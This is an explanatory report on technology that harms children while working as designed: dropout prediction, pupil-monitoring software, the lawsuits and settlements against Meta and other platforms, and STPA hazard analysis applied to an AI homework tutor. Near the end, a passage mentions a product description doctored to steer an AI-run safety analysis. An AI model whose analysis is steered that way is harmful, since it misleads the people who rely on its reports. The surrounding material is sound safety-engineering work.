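*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), a critique of AI in education, argues that dropout prediction perpetuates injustice however accurate it is, because it continues a long history of stigmatising the "dropout". Pupils told The Markup that the high-risk label was discouraging. Newton, who had three jobs and was president of his school's Black Student Union, objected to the state trying to predict anything about him and thought it should instead help pupils who needed "a home or lifesaving resources".

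But he and Townsend only learned that DEWS existed when a reporter contacted them. A label cannot dishearten a pupil who has never heard of it, but it can still harm her if a red mark beside her name makes her teachers expect less of her or steer her away from a hard course, and she would not know why. Nobody measured whether this happened in Wisconsin. The Markup reported that the labels upset pupils once they knew about them, which is a different harm.

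A spokesman for Wisconsin's DPI told García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, that the department had been hearing concerns for some time, was studying its warning systems and was considering changes. Wisconsin DPI (2023) then wrote to districts that it was pausing DEWS and a companion system for college readiness from 12 October 2023, and told schools to rely on local data. It did not say that the scores were inaccurate or unfair. In August 2026, the department still described the future of both systems on its website as under evaluation.

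### Software that reads pupils' messages

A third kind of system monitors pupils for signs of current danger. Gaggle, the best-known American product, scans the emails, documents, chats and images in pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. Cai (2026) reports in *Beyond the Classroom* that it covers more than 5.8 million pupils in over 1,500 school districts.

The companies don't publish their error rates, so the best public figures come from a records request by the Associated Press. Fortune (2025) reported that Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts to schools in Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months, and that officials there judged almost two-thirds of them to be of no concern. Homework set off more than 200 of them. According to the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says that trained staff remove false positives before it alerts a school, so these alerts had already passed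 a human check.

A system can be good at finding children in danger and still produce a high share of false alarms. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 pupils, 50 are at serious risk this year. The software finds 40 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other pupils, or about 100. It has then found four-fifths of the pupils at risk, but about seven in ten of its alerts are false. In Lawrence, the remaining third came to more than 400 alerts that officials thought worth attention. The Lawrence figures do not show how many pupils in trouble the software missed.

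False alarms do most damage when adults treat them as certain. Deepfake Watch lists a pupil who wrote that they were "gonna die" after a fitness test in Crocs, and an art student who lost part of a portfolio because the software flagged a photograph of girls in tank tops as child pornography. The worst case on its list is an eighth-grader in Tennessee who spent a night in jail over an offensive joke. According to UNB, Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, criticised how the adults handled the joke and said the system exists to help schools intervene early, not to bring in the police.

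### When the alert is right

Some of the pupils whom Gaggle harmed had been flagged correctly. In Durham, North Carolina, an alert about self-harm led a pupil's family to find out about the pupil's sexuality or gender identity, according to an LGBTQ+ advocate quoted by Newsday. In records from Vancouver, Washington, reporters found at least six pupils who had potentially been outed to school staff after writing about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with their gender. A more accurate detector would have disclosed the same things, because an adult has to see what the child wrote to judge the alert.

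Anyone with a link could also open the Vancouver files, which had no password and still contained pupils' names, according to The Hechinger Report. Fixing this security failure would protect pupils from strangers, but not from the staff the software is designed to inform.

WUSF's *Students have been called to the office* (2025) reports that nearly 500 alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Critics say these interventions often stemmed from offhand remarks and can traumatise pupils. A hospital may be the right place for a child about to attempt suicide, but the totals don't show how many of the 72 needed to be there. Police are less clearly the right people to help a child in distress, but EFF, a digital-rights group, says schools often pass alerts to them because the schools lack mental-health staff.

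The software may also have saved some children's lives. Cai reports supporters' claim that Gaggle helps schools prevent tragedies, and the investigation that uncovered the Vancouver records found that monitoring often helped counsellors reach pupils who might otherwise have struggled in silence. Nobody can count how many pupils are alive because of an alert, since a pupil who gets help and survives might have survived anyway. In 2023 the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, according to *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*. EFF goes further, citing RAND's research as showing that the software may do more harm than good. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of RAND's researchers, said that without enough counsellors, more alerts won't improve suicide prevention.

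His point can be put as a calculation. If p is the chance that an alert is genuine, B is the good that a response does when it is, and C is the harm it does when it isn't, then responding is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when p is greater than C/(B + C). If the response is a quiet talk with a counsellor, and helping a child in danger does 1,000 times as much good as a needless talk does harm, the school should follow up any alert with more than about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being genuine. If the school sends the police instead, and this does 50 times as much harm to a child who was joking while B stays the same, the threshold rises to nearly 5%. Software tuned for counsellors is therefore far too sensitive for a school that sends the police. An alert that reveals a pupil's secret can do serious harm even when it is genuine, so the calculation then needs another term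 for that harm.

### Whose target, and whose appeal

If the second and third pupils in the invented A-level class swapped places, an A would pass from one to the other, but the school's and the country's results would stay the same. Ofqual could therefore have hit the government's target exactly while giving the A to the wrong pupil. Likewise, DEWS could rank pupils well whether or not anybody helped them, and a district can answer every Gaggle alert within minutes without knowing whether the pupil ever confided in an adult again.

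The institutions had good reasons for these targets. Universities need grades that mean the same from year to year, states have to decide where to send scarce tutors, and a principal who ignored a suicide note would not be forgiven. But each institution suffers much more from one kind of error than the other. A school that misses a real threat faces grieving parents and perhaps a lawsuit, but if it treats a joke as a threat, most of the harm falls on the pupil.

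An appeal would shift some of that burden back to the institution and show it where its system goes wrong. For that to work, a pupil has to know about the decision, have grounds that count against it, and win in time. *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020), Ofqual's guide for pupils and parents, leaves appeals over how the model operated to the school. A pupil's most natural argument, that her work deserved an A, was irrelevant because the formula ignored her work. She could sit an exam in the autumn instead, but most university courses would have begun by then. In Wisconsin, pupils could not dispute a label they had never heard of. Tim Reiland, a father of two teenagers, told reporters he'd had no idea that their previous schools in Oklahoma monitored them. Even a successful appeal cannot undo what a family has learned about their child from an alert.

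Pupils' ability to see what a system has decided about them seems to matter as much as a formal right to object. Pupils across England got their A-level grades on the same morning and could compare them with what they had expected, and the model was withdrawn within days. DEWS had labelled children for a decade before a reporter told two of them about it.

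## How courts and regulators treat harm without malfunction

A child harmed by an app usually has to sue the company or hope that a government will. Such lawsuits are simplest when the product has a manufacturing defect, meaning that it falls short of the maker's own specification. For example, a buyer injured when a cracked bottle explodes can compare the bottle with its specification and show that it fell short. A feed that keeps a girl awake until two in the morning may match its specification exactly, so she needs another kind of claim.

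### Claims that do not need a malfunction

A design defect is a danger present in every correctly made copy of a product. In many American states, the plaintiff (the person suing) has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The alternative to a feed might be the same feed without notifications at night. California also lets a plaintiff win by showing that the product was less safe than its ordinary users would expect.

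Product liability law developed around physical goods, and judges disagree about whether an app is a product at all. A federal judge treated Character.AI's chatbot as one in 2025. In 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the lawsuits against social media companies in Los Angeles, rejected the product-liability claims before her but let the plaintiffs pursue negligence claims. The European Union has settled the question with its new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

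Negligence concerns what the company did, so it matters less whether an app is a product. The plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure harmed her. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that turning off night-time notifications for a million teenagers would cost a company $2 million a year and spare one in 10,000 of them an illness that costs $50,000. The precaution would prevent $5 million of harm, so leaving it out is negligent. If it would spare only one in 100,000, it would prevent $500,000 of harm, and the company could reasonably do without it. Jurors rarely do this calculation, but it shows why the scientific dispute over the probability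 of harm matters so much in court.

A company can also be liable for failing to warn people about a danger that it knew or should have known about and that they would not have recognised themselves. The company's internal research is useful evidence for this claim. The claim fits the case of a parent who would have kept her daughter off the app if she had known the danger, but an on-screen warning does less for a 13-year-old who already finds it hard to stop using the app.

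Governments can also sue for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole public has a right to, such as clean air. The state does not have to prove which children became ill because of the product. If it wins, a judge can order the company to reduce the harm or pay to clean it up. American states used nuisance law against opioid manufacturers with mixed results. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law should not cover making and selling lawful products.

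States can also sue companies under consumer-protection laws for deceiving the public about a risk. A company can break these laws by what it says about a product, even if the product works as designed.

### Getting past Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, prevents American courts from treating a platform as "the publisher or speaker" of what its users post. If a boy watches a video that praises self-harm, his parents generally can't sue the platform for hosting it. Plaintiffs have therefore sued over features the companies built themselves, such as autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications.

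*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) was an early success for plaintiffs. Snapchat offered a filter that displayed a user's speed over a photo or video, and the parents of two young men who died in a high-speed car crash argued that it encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court let the case continue because Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything its users posted.

That reasoning works well for notifications and less well for a recommendation feed, whose function is to choose among users' posts. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits against social media companies, assessed the plaintiffs' claims feature by feature. She allowed claims about weak parental controls, poor age checks and filters that alter a user's appearance, but held that Section 230 barred claims about recommendation algorithms, endless feeds and the lack of default limits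 on session length.

In April 2026, Massachusetts's highest court ruled that Section 230 does not automatically protect companies from claims about how they design and operate their products, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026). That summary comes from the winning side, but the ruling did allow the state to pursue its claim that Meta designed Instagram to addict young users.

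As critics of the distinction between design and content point out, an endless feed of bus timetables would harm nobody, so content is nearly always part of the cause. But a harm can have more than one legal cause, so a plaintiff can win by showing that the design contributed. The design's contribution is hard to prove because few studies have varied the design while holding the content constant.

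### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

A young woman from Chico, California, identified in court as K.G.M., brought the first of these cases to reach a verdict. She said that the design of Instagram and YouTube had made her ill. Jurors had to decide whether the companies had been negligent and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. Under California law, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the main cause.

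In March 2026 the jury found that both companies had designed their apps negligently and failed to warn of the dangers. It awarded the plaintiff $6 million in total (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026). The jurors split 10–2, which was enough because California requires only nine of twelve to agree in a civil case.

The companies argued that her difficulties came from other parts of her life. Nobody can know how her childhood would have gone without Instagram, so this is a natural defence, but the substantial-factor test weakens it. Jurors could accept that other things had hurt her badly and still find that the apps had made her worse.

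MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that a California judge in June refused requests from Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to overturn the verdict. A judge can let a verdict stand without agreeing with it if reasonable jurors could have reached it on the evidence. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July. Appeals courts mostly review questions of law, so the appeal is more likely to clarify how far Section 230 extends than whether Instagram harmed K.G.M.

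A $6 million award means little to Meta, which takes in that much about every 16 minutes at its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The company's concern is the number of other plaintiffs, because social media companies face thousands of lawsuits and a thousand awards of that size would total $6 billion.

The second Los Angeles trial, which opened in late October, ended without a verdict. The plaintiffs were S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi (Novak Jones, 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). They said they had started on YouTube as early as age 3 and on the other platforms at about 9, and they blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits. K.D.B. settled with Meta during jury selection on undisclosed terms (*Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap*, 2026). That left Snap as the only defendant,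 and it settled on 2 November.

The two teenagers whose cases followed K.G.M.'s either settled or dropped their claims, as Novak Jones reports, and the first school district with a trial date settled with every company. Cases that reach a jury are a poor sample of all the claims filed, because companies have good reason to settle when a plaintiff's evidence is strong, and plaintiffs tend to drop claims when it is weak.

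### New Mexico and the pollution comparison

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In the first of two trial stages, a jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. According to Huamani and Schuettler, the jurors decided that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Sexual exploitation largely involves adults misusing the platforms, so only part of the verdict concerns platforms that harm children by working as designed.

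Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the nuisance claim himself in August 2026. He compared Facebook and Instagram to factories and the psychological harm to children to their pollution. The comparison is close to Leveson's example of a reliable but unsafe chemical plant, which poisons its neighbours while everything inside it works. It also explains how nuisance law could apply, since a polluter is liable for its pollution even if the factory is working properly.

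Biedscheid found that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to keep people, especially teenagers, on its platforms longer. He considered these features partly responsible for the number of young people who suffered from depression, anxiety or eating disorders, harmed themselves or were at risk of suicide. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund. ABC News reports that $420 million of this is for treatment, $90 million for screening and assessment, and $33 million for prevention and awareness. The rest pays for referrals and oversight.

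He also ordered changes to the platforms, including a cap of 90 hours a month for under-18s, mandatory warnings, like counts hidden by default and restrictions on AI chatbots. But he did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations. He reasoned that other platforms use them too, so restricting only Meta's would harm the company.

Biedscheid's reason has some merit because teenagers can switch between apps, although a judge would not normally let a factory keep polluting because the factory next door does the same. If a less compelling feed cut a boy's Instagram use from three hours a day to two, and he spent 50 of the saved minutes on TikTok, Meta would lose a third of his time but he would gain only ten minutes away from both apps. However, the argument does not explain why the court spared these features but not the rest of the platform, since a monthly cap that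 applies only to Meta also sends teenagers to its competitors.

The order also covers only children in New Mexico, sets no deadline, and faces an appeal. The cap works out at three hours a day, so it would not affect a child who uses Instagram for two and a half hours every night. Huamani and Schuettler explain that federal privacy law also prevents the court from making Meta collect personal data from under-13s to check their ages. New Mexico won a much larger award, $25 billion, in October, but in a different case about deceiving users over privacy and content (Associated Press, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach*, 2026).

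### The settlement with the states

Less than three weeks after the New Mexico order, Meta settled with the District of Columbia, three territories and every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. A federal trial had begun in Oakland on 18 August before Judge Gonzalez Rogers, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had just started testifying, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The states accused Meta of designing features to addict children, hiding the risks, and collecting data on under-13s without their parents' consent.

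The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out many of the terms. Users under 18 have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Their notifications stop from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. Meta must also ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, identify users under 18, remove those under 13 and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The Massachusetts Attorney General adds that Meta's apps must interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again after 60 and 90 minutes of total use in a day.

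| Feature | New Mexico order | Settlement with the states |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the platforms | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day by default |
| Like counts | Hidden by default on minors' accounts | Disabled on teenagers' own posts |
| Autoplay | Unchanged | Prompt with an option to turn it off |
| Personalised recommendations | Unchanged | Prompt with an option to turn them off |

The settlement is stricter about time but leaves the feed mostly as it was. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University calls the optional feed a "major missed opportunity" in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026). She says that few people change their default settings, and that the alternative is a chronological feed, which users dislike and which may not serve them better. When Meta let users hide like counts, fewer than 1% did, which supports her first point. The time limits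 are much more likely to have an effect because they are on by default.

The deal addresses Biedscheid's worry about competitors by making some terms depend on what other platforms do. If they accept similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour and the night-time block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta pays up to $17.1 billion over ten years, but $5 billion of that depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, which gives the states a large financial reason to pursue those companies. If the states succeeded, Meta would pay more but would no longer lose teenagers' time to apps without limits.

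The settlement total is a poor measure of the harm to children because it reflects what each side feared from a trial. Massachusetts's share also settles claims about Facebook's handling of personal data in the Cambridge Analytica affair. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Jackson estimates the cost to Meta at about three months' profit.

Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal for the 29 states in the federal case after pressing the lawyers on its details. States that had sued in their own courts also needed those courts' approval, and Massachusetts said it would request this jointly with Meta.

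An independent auditor will monitor compliance, with wide access to information and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general. The auditor can confirm that Instagram shuts off at midnight, but that won't show whether teenagers sleep better. The settlement also provides for a research foundation, which could be more useful on that question if it gets data from Meta that outside researchers have lacked. Because the protections arrive over four to six months, researchers could also compare teenagers who get them early with those who get them late, provided that Meta doesn't choose who goes first.

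### The European Commission's findings

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the serious risks that their design creates, including risks to minors and to mental health, and to take reasonable measures to reduce them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for doing this badly, even if nobody can prove that its feed made a particular teenager ill.

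In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spent on the app at night. It also thought users could dismiss the app's screen-time tools too easily. TikTok called the findings false and meritless. The November findings on TikTok's "For You" feed, which the company also rejects, concern what the feed shows as well as how long people watch it.

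The Commission's July 2026 findings on Instagram and Facebook are also preliminary. A preliminary finding is more like a charge than a conviction, because the company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The company can also offer changes to end the case.

This approach avoids two of the difficulties in the American cases. The Commission can require similar changes from all the big platforms, so no company has to give up autoplay while its competitors keep it. It can also act on a risk before researchers agree on how many children have been harmed. But a company could satisfy the Commission with a thorough risk assessment and modest changes that leave children no better off.

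### Objections about speech and precedent

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects platforms when they decide what to include in a feed according to their own standards, as it protects editors. The Court did not decide whether this protection covers a feed whose algorithm responds solely to how users behave online. This is the most important open question for children, because a feed that ranks videos by predicted viewing time is close to that description.

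Companies that call their recommendations expression risk losing the protection of Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for other people's speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who had tried a "blackout challenge" after TikTok recommended a video of it. The court reasoned that Section 230 does not protect the recommendations if they are TikTok's own speech. Other appeals courts have treated recommending posts as part of publishing them, which keeps the protection.

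Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, objects that the settlement includes restrictions on speech that states cannot impose directly. Gonzalez Rogers's rulings give this some support. In 2023 she held that Section 230 barred claims over the platforms' lack of default time limits and night-time blocks, and in 2026 she approved the settlement, which contains both.

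Defenders of the Meta settlement answer that the company agreed to it. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who has her own doubts about the terms, told Jackson that Meta's consent largely resolves the constitutional questions. Weiland (2026), in *No, the Meta Settlement Isn't a First Amendment Problem*, goes further, arguing that technology companies have spent decades using the First Amendment to strike down consumer-protection laws, and that stretching it this far weakens its real purpose of protecting people's autonomy and self-government.

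Meta's consent is a good answer to any complaint it makes about the terms, but a 16-year-old who wants to read the news after two hours on Instagram agreed to nothing and, as Ruane says, may have no legal way to object. How much this matters depends on the term. Silencing notifications during lessons barely affects what anyone can say or read, and Ruane considers it reasonable on its own. She worries more about age checks, which require Meta to collect more data about everyone, and about limits on sexual content, which a government could use to censor material about LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health.

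A feed adapts to each user, and its owner can see when a 13-year-old is using it. Both facts make harm easier to foresee and prevent, which matters in negligence law. They also address a related worry, that if a company can be negligent for making a feed too absorbing, a publisher might be negligent for a novel that keeps children up all night. A novel does not adapt to its reader, and its publisher has no record of when she reads it. This distinction would not protect every harmless product, since a good learning app also adapts to a child and records her hours, but a plaintiff suing over the app would still have to prove harm.

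The verdicts and settlements so far have set little precedent. A jury's verdict does not bind other juries, and a settlement does not bind companies that did not sign it. Binding rules will come from appeals such as Meta's in the K.G.M. case, where the court could overturn the verdict without deciding anything about how social media affects health.

### What a verdict or a settlement proves

A civil jury has to find only that a claim is more likely true than not. For an illness with many causes, lawyers sometimes use a formula to connect this standard to population studies. If an exposure multiplies the risk of an illness by R, and the whole increase is causal, the chance that the exposure caused a given exposed person's illness is (R − 1)/R. When R is 2, the chance is 50%.

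Among the British girls in the study that Haidt and Rausch rely on, R was 2.65 for the heaviest users, which gives a 62% chance that social media caused a depressed girl's illness. A jury could reasonably find for a girl from that group on this figure alone. But if half of the extra risk arose because depressed girls use social media more, the chance would fall to 31%, and she should lose unless she had other evidence, which might come from her medical records or from a recovery each time she gave up the app. The formula also leaves out people who would have become ill anyway but became worse because of the app.

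The K.G.M. jury therefore answered a narrower question than the one researchers argue about. If the jurors were right, Instagram and YouTube harmed at least one person. That is compatible with large harm to a whole generation, and with Nesi's view that serious impairment affects a small number of people. Biedscheid's finding about rates of illness across New Mexico is closer to the scientific question, but it is one judge's assessment of the experts each side chose to call, and researchers looking at the same studies still disagree.

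A settlement is weaker evidence than either. Meta could have paid because it expected to lose on the science, feared an unpredictable jury, or did not want more documents to come out. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, thinks Meta settled to prevent the release of more documents and to keep its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, off the witness stand.

Lawsuits can still help researchers by forcing companies to disclose what they know. Outsiders learned about Project Mercury, Meta's study of people who stopped using Facebook for a week, because school districts sued. Settlements interrupt this disclosure. Grosshans welcomed many of the settlement's protections but told Jackson that she would have preferred the Oakland trial to continue, so that the public could hear more about what Meta knew and when. That trial ended before Zuckerberg had testified, and Snap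 settled in November before its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, could testify in Los Angeles.

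## Analysing a design for harm before it is built

Court orders and settlements usually change a product after children have used it for years. A team can look for harm much earlier, while the product is still a description and easy to change. But engineers often look for parts that might fail, and that search would miss an endless feed or a flattering chatbot, which can harm children while working as designed.

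### What a search for faults leaves out

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe how rental cars once brought Washington State's ferries to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The devices and the ferries all worked properly, but the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and tow trucks had to pull the disabled cars off.

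Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the 1940s, is a standard way to search for faults. Analysts list everything a product is supposed to do and each way it could fail to do it. They score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

Suppose the specification for a homework chatbot for 13-year-olds requires a correct full solution within ten seconds. A wrong solution might score 6 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 5 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 120. A slow one might score 2, 5 and 1, which multiply to 10. A correct, prompt solution for a pupil who has not tried the problem gets no score, because the chatbot met its specification. Analysts would count that solution as a failure if they had defined the chatbot's function as helping pupils learn,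 but they will leave it out if they copy the functions from the specification.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's account of accidents, starts from the harm and works back to the decisions that could cause it. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA identified all the causes the others did and many more. In some cases the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. That is a good test of a method, although Leveson and Thomas developed STPA themselves.

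### Losses and hazards

Analysts begin by asking everyone with a stake in the product what they could lose. A loss can be anything they value, so a term's algebra qualifies as well as an injury. For the tutor, the list might include these:

- L1: The pupil does not learn what the exercise was meant to teach.
- L2: The pupil loses sleep over her homework or gives up on the subject.
- L3: The teacher has a false idea of what the pupil can do.

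The company could add lost revenue. Stakeholders can rank the losses, which forces them to decide openly whether the child's come first.

Next come the hazards, which have to be system states that the designers can do something about. The company can't control whether a pupil is tired or has an exam tomorrow, but it has some control over these:

- H1: A pupil finishes an exercise without practising the skill it is for (leads to L1 and L3).
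- H2: A pupil is stuck and has no help that she can use (leads to L1 and L2).

Stating the opposite of a hazard gives a rule for the design. Without H2, a tutor that refused to help anyone would satisfy the analysis.

### Who controls what

The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, with instructions running down the page and information running back up. A table can show the same content.

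| Controller | What it controls | Information it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Company | The tutor's instructions, training and updates | Minutes of use, ratings, complaints |
| School | Which tutor pupils use, and its settings | Cost, number of users |
| Teacher | Homework and marks | Finished homework |
| Tutor | Hints, corrections and solutions | What the pupil types |

Nothing in the last column shows what a pupil can do alone. Pupils' ratings would not show it, because the pupils in the Turkish trial who learned less did not notice. Finished homework would not show it either, because the tutor may have done the work.

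### When a correct action is unsafe

In the third step, the analysts ask when each action would cause a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four possibilities: not taking the action, taking it, taking it at the wrong time, and continuing it for too long or stopping it too soon. The tutor's action "give the full solution" is safe in some situations and unsafe in others.

| Possibility | Unsafe when | Hazard |
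|---|---|---|
| The tutor does not give the solution | The pupil has tried several times and hints have not helped | H2 |
| The tutor gives the solution | The pupil has not yet tried the problem | H1 |
| The tutor gives it too early | She has made one slip that she could find herself | H1 |
| The tutor gives it too late | She has already handed in the homework and moved on | H2 |

The fourth possibility does not apply to giving a solution, which happens all at once. It would apply to hints, since a tutor that keeps giving them can leave the pupil with nothing to work out.

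The second row is the harm that the FMEA left out. The tutor's same action is harmless when a pupil has finished the problem and wants to check her work. This is why Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts write down the context of every unsafe action. They point out that engineers would never have included an action that was unsafe in all contexts.

### How it could come about

The last step is to find out why the tutor might give a solution to a pupil who has not tried. Several causes are possible, and each needs a different remedy:

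- The company told the tutor to follow the pupil's instructions, or trained it on ratings that reward quick answers.
- The tutor has the wrong idea of what she has done. She types "I've tried everything", and it has no way to check.
- The company gets no information about unaided work, so it never learns that the instructions are a problem.
- The tutor withholds the solution, and she gets it from another chatbot.

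When a part breaks because its users lack information, it is easy to blame the part. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals often broke, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator didn't show the nose dipping as the plane came to a stop, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The best solution was to show the dip in the simulator, rather than buy stronger pedals or retrain the pilots.

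Two design requirements for the tutor follow from these causes.

1. The tutor must withhold the full solution to a set exercise until the pupil has entered a step of her own. If she is still stuck after two hints, it must show her the solution and then set her a similar problem.
2. The company must regularly test what pupils can do with the tutor switched off, and must not release an update that lowers those results.

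The first requirement deals with both hazards, and the second supplies the missing information. "Two hints" is a guess that the company would have to test. Neither requirement stops her from opening another chatbot, so the school might also need pupils to do some of the work in class. Because STPA looks for the worst case, it gives no probabilities and can't show which cause is most common.

### What happened when researchers tried this on AI

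Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University and various co-authors have published much of the work on using these methods for AI. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to software that generates images from text. They first interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such software and held workshops with 15 artists. They covered three stages: preparing the training data, combining several models into a product, and an artist's use of it. They listed 47 failures using FMEA and 47 unsafe actions using STPA, with some overlap. Each analysis of one stage took 10 to 12 hours.

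Both methods found that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA found that the safety team might send its requirements to the product team too late. No test of the model could reveal that problem, because it lies in how the company works. But the researchers could check their lists only against problems that others had already reported, and they did not try to analyse the model's internal design.

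Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, then applied STPA to three systems: one that predicts blood infections in premature babies, one that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and one that generates images for film storyboards. The infection alarm could pass an accuracy audit and still contribute to a baby's death if a doctor misread it. If a hospital required doctors to act on the alarm, the software would in effect be controlling the doctors. Something similar would happen with the homework tutor if teachers gave marks for time spent on it. Traditional STPA does not usually consider that an update or a new use can give a system abilities its safeguards were not designed for, so the researchers had to add this as a type of cause.

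STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, which Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge is a poor way to describe social influence. A diagram of a companion chatbot can show that it sends messages and a boy replies, but it takes somebody who knows about adolescence to see that he may be falling in love. The results also depend on who does the analysis, so the researchers suggest having several people do it and comparing their lists.

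de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, brought in outsiders. They studied software that helps officials in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare, which the city describes in a public register of its algorithms. Eight people from the city, from ombudsmen's offices and from civil society groups mapped how the system worked. Their maps helped the researchers identify hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including people who could not contest a wrong decision. According to the register, the city had already assessed the system's effects on privacy and fundamental rights. The city may have found the same hazards privately, but a citizen reading the register could not tell.

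Companies may soon leave much of this work to AI, which can fill in a table of unsafe actions in seconds. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools. The hazards it identifies include a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors, and a product description doctored to steer the analysis. A company that wanted a clean result would be tempted to doctor the description.

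Rismani and co-authors did not follow any of these products to find out which predicted hazards occurred or which harms their lists had missed. Their studies are good evidence that a few people can produce a long list of plausible problems in a few days, but not that the list is complete or that a company would act on it.

Neither method can settle whether a product should exist. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of software that guesses people's gender, which a hazard analysis could make only marginally safer without addressing whether anyone should automate the task. Likewise, STPA could improve an AI girlfriend for 14-year-olds in dozens of ways without settling whether anyone should sell one.

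### Child rights impact assessment

A child rights impact assessment begins with that broader question. UNICEF's *Assessing child rights impacts in relation to the digital environment* describes it as a process by which companies evaluate how their operations, products and services affect children's rights under the UN Convention. UNICEF provides a spreadsheet, and its *Guidance for Assessors* explains how to fill it in and turn the results into recommendations. An assessment usually goes roughly as follows.

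1. The company works out which children the product could affect, including those who never use it.
2. It gathers evidence about them from research, complaints and similar products.
3. It consults children and adults who know them well.
4. It goes through the rights in the Convention, judging how serious each effect could be, how many children it could reach, how likely it is and how hard it would be to put right.
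5. It changes the product, or explains why it has not.
6. It publishes the findings and repeats the assessment when the product changes.

*Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026) recommends following the assessment with continuous monitoring and a way for people to complain, so that its predictions can be checked against evidence.

For the homework tutor, the relevant rights include education, rest and play, privacy, and freedom from discrimination. A child rights assessment is therefore a good way to identify losses for the first step of STPA. It is less useful for working out how a loss could happen. For example, an assessor could write "may affect the right to education" without discovering that the problem arises when a pupil has not yet tried the work.

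The Convention also gives children a right to be heard on matters that affect them, and 5Rights Foundation's *Child Rights by Design* tells companies to listen to children's views during product design. Pupils might tell the tutor's designers, for example, that everyone will type "x = 5" to unlock the solution. The designers would then have to require a step that relates to the problem. But confident children from interested families are the most likely to attend these sessions, and a teenager who confides in a chatbot every night may not want to discuss it in front of company staff and other strangers.

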